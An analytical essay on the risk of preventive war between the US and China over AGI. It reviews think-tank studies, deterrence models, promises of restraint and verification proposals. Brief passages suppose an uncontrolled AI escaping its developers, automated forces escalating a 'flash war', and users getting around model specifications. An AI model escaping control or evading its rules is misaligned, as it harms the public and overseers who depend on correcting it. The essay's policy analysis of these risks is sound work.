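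Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on sabotaging the leading state's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes says a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to TechRadar, he calls attacks with missiles and bombs the "most dangerous" option, with the greatest risk of escalation. At an event about the study, he said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

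The study's nine recommendations do not include bombing China. The closest is for the United States to hold a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The others include preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and creating diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

Several accounts overstated the study's claims. Wilkins and TechRadar wrote that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, but he only assumes it for the sake of analysis. TechRadar's headline presented an option he called the most dangerous as an instruction to bomb. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, described a proposal to study intervention as a proposal to carry it out.

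*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, also treated the study as advocacy of force, and warned that its ideas could become American policy because CNAS is close to the government. Treating the study as advocacy misreads its recommendations, although they do call for Washington to prepare to decide whether to attack. Chinese planners could see a reason to disperse their data centres or put them underground even if they thought an attack was unlikely.

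## What do governments believe, and can they be reassured?

Leaders decide whether to attack based on what they think AGI will do, and they may be wrong. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that the speed of progress towards AGI matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers expect.

Leaders who fear a rival's AI will start a war only if they also conclude that force would help. Many governments dislike and fear one another, yet wars between states have been rare, especially in the last 80 years. Mueller therefore sees no reason why deterrence should work less well for AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. But people who predict AGI dominance are trying to persuade leaders of something very close to that.

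### Is uncertainty or speed the greater danger?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. The problem is worst when other states cannot tell defence from preparation for attack, as they often cannot with AI.

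Kreps concludes that fast progress toward AGI that rivals can observe would be safer than slow, unclear progress. She also expects AGI to help prevent crises, for example by predicting how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. Governments could keep their own simulation systems but agree on common assumptions and formats, so that both sides in a crisis would see similar forecasts.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the danger is speed. He notes that outside testing of new models now lasts days or weeks, whereas companies used to hold some models back for many months. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to talk to each other, but with AI the situation could change within weeks or months. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate before anyone understands what is happening, much as automated trading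 did in the stock market crash of May 2010.

Part of the disagreement is about dates. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He also expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025, but models still did badly at complex debugging in 2026, so his dates may be too early.

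Suppose the uncertain period lasts ten years and carries a 1 percent risk of war each year, or about 10 percent in total. Cutting it to two years would reduce the total to 2 percent if the yearly risk stayed the same. But if rushing raised the yearly risk to 5 percent, the total would again be about 10 percent. Shortening the period this much therefore reduces the total risk only if the yearly risk stays below about five times its original level.

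Kreps blames deep uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. But the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis happened after the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, when both sides had it. The arrival of AGI might similarly leave governments unsure what their rivals could do with it. Her proposal also needs openness, and she accepts that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. A close race would make openness harder to get.

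### What does the American government believe?

American leaders often talk as if they were in a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and two co-authors, also quotes Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's aim of "global AI dominance".

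These statements are good evidence that the government wants to lead in AI, but weak evidence that it expects AGI to defeat nuclear deterrence. They do not describe what the winner could do to the loser, and a president who saw AI mainly as a valuable export industry could use the same slogans as one who expected a decisive weapon.

The government's actions suggest a less dramatic belief. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened export controls, for instance by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 endorses open-weight models, which Chinese laboratories can download as easily as American laboratories can. A government that expected AGI to decide its survival would probably be more careful with chips and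 models.

Budgets are further evidence of this. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, the Pentagon's AI office made awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. Even if each company could receive that much, the $800 million total would be about 0.1 percent of what the largest American technology companies are expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

This evidence isn't conclusive. Some of the US government's spending may be secret, and it has less reason to pay for AGI if private companies are already trying to build it. Chip sales may also reflect commercial pressure more than any view about AGI. But so far the government has acted more like one that wants to win an important economic and military competition than one that expects the competition to end in total victory.

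Michael Mazarr similarly argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. Leaders this confident have little reason to attack a rival's AI programme. Their confidence might disappear if China seemed about to catch up. Burdette and Demelash think a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

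### Is China racing to AGI?

Rendall and colleagues write that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely created the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. In August 2026, for example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of measures to speed up American innovation and slow rivals.

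A company's financial interest in a claim is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the claim false. There are also signs of change. In October 2025, for example, NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, though that is far from organising an economy around it.

Mazarr says most reports on Chinese officials' views agree that the officials do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This is close to Jeffrey Ding's argument about spreading a technology through an economy. The officials also think that China's open models, though less powerful, could win lasting influence abroad. Leaders who hold this view have little reason to attack American data centres, because they do not expect American AGI to leave them helpless.

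Public statements are a poor guide to secret plans, since a government racing in secret would want to appear relaxed. If China concentrated its scarce chips in one secret project, or banned its companies from publishing their best models, that would be better evidence of a race.

Beijing's beliefs also depend on how it interprets American companies. Research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as part of American state power. When the head of an American AI company predicts an unbeatable lead, Chinese officials may therefore take it as a statement about what Washington will be able to do. Such predictions could convince China that a race is under way and lead it to start racing.

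### What RAND's exercises found

A crisis would probably come between these general attitudes and a decision to attack. Predd and colleagues simulated such a crisis six times with the same scenario. Participants advised the American president, and someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion.

In the first part, intelligence agencies reported that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company announced that its system had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for help. Participants had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and considered giving AI companies access to classified data.

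Believers in a first-mover advantage favoured an aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is worrying because those procedures might catch a false alarm. Participants more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

Six discussions are a small sample, and the scenario assumed that China was racing to AGI, which is one of the main points in dispute. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage may already have been more hawkish, so the exercises cannot show that the belief caused their recommendations. A stronger test would randomly assign groups to receive intelligence reports with different estimates of how long the lead would last, either months or years. Even that test would provide little evidence about how Chinese leaders would react.

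### Should anyone warn them?

Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers' tendency to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may make preventive war less likely. They offer no direct evidence for the suggestion, but it is plausible, because governments seldom start wars over dangers they do not believe in. They add that the same disbelief could lead governments to neglect the risk of losing control of AI.

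Persuading leaders to take AGI seriously may therefore make an AI disaster less likely but preventive war more likely. Suppose that if leaders remain unconvinced, there is a 1 percent chance of preventive war and a 5 percent chance that an uncontrolled AI causes a disaster. If a warning raises the chance of war to 3 percent but lowers the chance of a disaster to 2 percent, the combined risk falls from about 6 to 5 percent. If the chance of a disaster falls only to 4 percent, the combined risk rises to about 7 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, so it is hard to be confident whether warning leaders or staying silent is safer.

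Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is already insecure. He admits that the American government has little influence on how AGI is portrayed compared with companies that want to attract investors.

A warning about losing control of AI gives governments more reason to cooperate, because no state benefits if its rival builds a superintelligence that escapes. But the warning is not purely reassuring, because fear of losing control is also one of the motives for sabotage under MAIM.

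Disbelief is also an unreliable protection. If leaders doubt AGI only because they have never seen it, one convincing demonstration could change their minds when they have little time to think. Mazarr expects smaller shocks to come first, such as terrorists using AI or AI systems causing harm on their own. Governments might learn about the technology gradually from these. Briefing governments early, including on the reasons to doubt a decisive advantage, would probably be safer than hoping they remain uninterested.

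### Three ways to prevent an attack

Mueller groups the measures that could discourage a preventive attack into protection, punishment and inducement. Each changes a different part of a government's calculation. The table uses an earlier example, in which leaders saw a 60 percent chance that their rival would dominate them and a 40 percent chance that an attack would prevent it. They put the loss from being dominated at 100 and the expected loss from the attack itself at 18.

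| Strategy | Example | What it changes | When the leaders would wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Dispersed data centres and better cybersecurity | Chance that an attack works | Below 30% instead of 40% |
| Punishment | A threat to retaliate | Expected cost of attacking | Above 24 instead of 18 |
| Inducement | Shared technology and reassurance about its use | Believed chance of being dominated | Below 45% instead of 60% |

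Small improvements in protection and reassurance can together prevent an attack that neither would prevent alone. If protection lowers the chance of success from 40 to 35 percent, the expected benefit of attacking is 21, and the leaders still attack. If reassurance instead lowers the believed chance of domination from 60 to 50 percent, the benefit is 20, and they still attack. With both changes, the benefit is 17.5, and they wait.

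Protection works whether or not a rival trusts anyone, but the defender has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. It also works badly against low-cost attacks, which can be worthwhile even if they will probably fail. In the example, a cyberattack that cost 1 and had only a 5 percent chance of preventing domination would still have an expected benefit of 3. Mueller notes that a state could also protect itself by destroying its rival's means of attack first, but that might start the war it was trying to avoid.

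Threats of punishment are most believable when they are meant to deter large attacks. Neither the United States nor China could expect to bomb hundreds of sites in the other's homeland without serious retaliation. A small or hidden attack is harder to deter. If a victim would impose 50 units of punishment but has only a 20 percent chance of identifying the attacker, the expected punishment is 10 units. With an 80 percent chance, the expected punishment rises to 40. Players in RAND's later war games struggled to identify attackers in time, and Mueller considers getting better at this one of the few measures with no obvious drawback.

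Threatening to hit the attacker's own AI programme may not be enough to deter an attack, because a country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to stop the leader. Precise red lines make a threat clearer, but a rival can also learn from them how far it can safely go.

Inducements work by making peace more attractive. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war partly because they thought their position was desperate. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. A one-off transfer of technology could make a rival stronger without giving it any lasting reason to keep the peace. Some measures also conflict, since a country cannot protect its data centres as well as possible while leaving them open to attack as a sign of good faith.

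### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest, examines how the United States could protect itself from a preventive war by convincing rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. It cites a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

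Fearon's commitment problem is especially severe here. A penalty that would deter the United States today might have little effect once it dominated the world. Its intentions could also change, because voters chose a new president or because overwhelming power changed the people who held it. Patell and Guest consider several ways to make a promise more believable.

| Measure | How it would work | Why a rival might doubt it |
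|---|---|---|
| Public promise | The United States would damage its reputation by breaking it | A dominant state might not care, and voters might approve |
| Immediate sacrifice | The United States pays a cost to show its sincerity | An aggressive government would pay it too |
| Escrow | The United States loses assets if it breaks its promise | The gains from domination might be larger |
| AI that refuses to help | Developers build systems that will not threaten other countries' survival | The rival cannot check every system |

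An immediate sacrifice could even be a sign of aggressive intent. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to any government, but an aggressive government would gain another 100 by dominating its rivals later. A peaceful government and an aggressive one would both give up 40 to appear peaceful, but only the aggressive one would give up 60.

Escrow avoids this problem because the United States would get its assets back only if it kept its promise. But the deposit would have to be enormous. A trillion dollars is about 3 percent of a year's American output today. After a decade of 30 percent annual growth, the same sum would be about 0.2 percent. Someone would also have to hold the assets where a country with a decisive advantage could not take them.

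Building AI that refuses to help would be more direct. Developers already write model specifications, documents that describe how their systems should behave, and they could add respect for other countries' sovereignty. But users often get around such rules. A rival would need to check the known systems and make sure there were no secret ones. It would also have to worry about ordinary scientific research that produced new weapons, and about AI that helped build a successor with fewer restrictions. Special hardware could prevent chips from running certain systems, but this may take several years to develop.

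Making such restrictions permanent would create its own danger, because a method that locked good principles into every future AI system could also lock in bad ones, and developers might be unable to correct their mistakes.

Restraint becomes more practical if a rival is unsure about AGI. Suppose Chinese leaders see an 80 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 90 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 70 percent chance that it would then use it against China. The chance of all three is about 50 percent, above the 45 percent threshold in the earlier example. Lowering the last estimate to 60 percent would reduce the total to 43 percent, and the leaders would wait. The United States would only have to convince them that it was somewhat less threatening than they had thought, not that it was harmless. If they expected to catch up, it would also have to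 keep its promise of restraint only until they did.

### Plans that depend less on trust

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy based on resilience, AGI Rideout, which would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare the United States to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. It aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, and would be useful whether AGI turned out to be decisive or disappointing. It could also make American leaders less afraid of a Chinese lead. It would do less to reassure China's leaders, who might see a better-protected American programme as one they could no longer stop.

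Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines resilience, better intelligence, promises not to attack the other side's AI, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. These parts do not fit together perfectly, because Beijing could see racing where Washington sees only spending to keep up. The plan also relies on both governments seeing the gradual transition that Mazarr expects, and he accepts that a sudden threshold could change their behaviour.

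Promises would be easier to believe if each side could check what the other was doing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control would fail because military and civilian AI are so similar. Inspectors who examined an advanced AI system might learn both military and commercial secrets, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's army.

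They propose making military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example with digital watermarks, separate hardware or isolated networks. Leading governments and companies would enforce common standards through an "AI cartel", which companies would join to gain access to government markets and support. Nuclear missiles and space rockets are a partial precedent. Both were deployed in similar ways in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the superpowers had put many missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still stood above ground. Military and civilian needs caused this difference, but it also made the two easier to tell apart.

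A label can show that a drone is military, but a data centre without one might still be used for military work, because an AGI could design weapons on the same computers that it used to design medicines. The proposal would therefore help more with AI in particular weapons than with the fear that a rival's AGI might invent new weapons.

Sharing safety research requires less trust, because each country benefits if the other keeps control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest doing the same with methods for controlling AI. Some of those methods might also make a rival's systems more useful, so governments would have to choose what to share.

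The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, a year after Mueller had recommended one. Patell and Guest think regular talks can give each side some evidence of the other's intentions, identify common interests and prepare the way for stronger commitments. Talks can also reveal whether a rival is starting to consider an attack. Repeated meetings are more useful than a single promise because intentions can change. But a government can easily give private assurances it doesn't mean, and they come from today's leaders rather than from whoever might one day control AGI. The talks would be more reassuring if they led to steps that a government planning to dominate its rival would want to avoid, such as letting outside inspectors monitor its largest AI projects.
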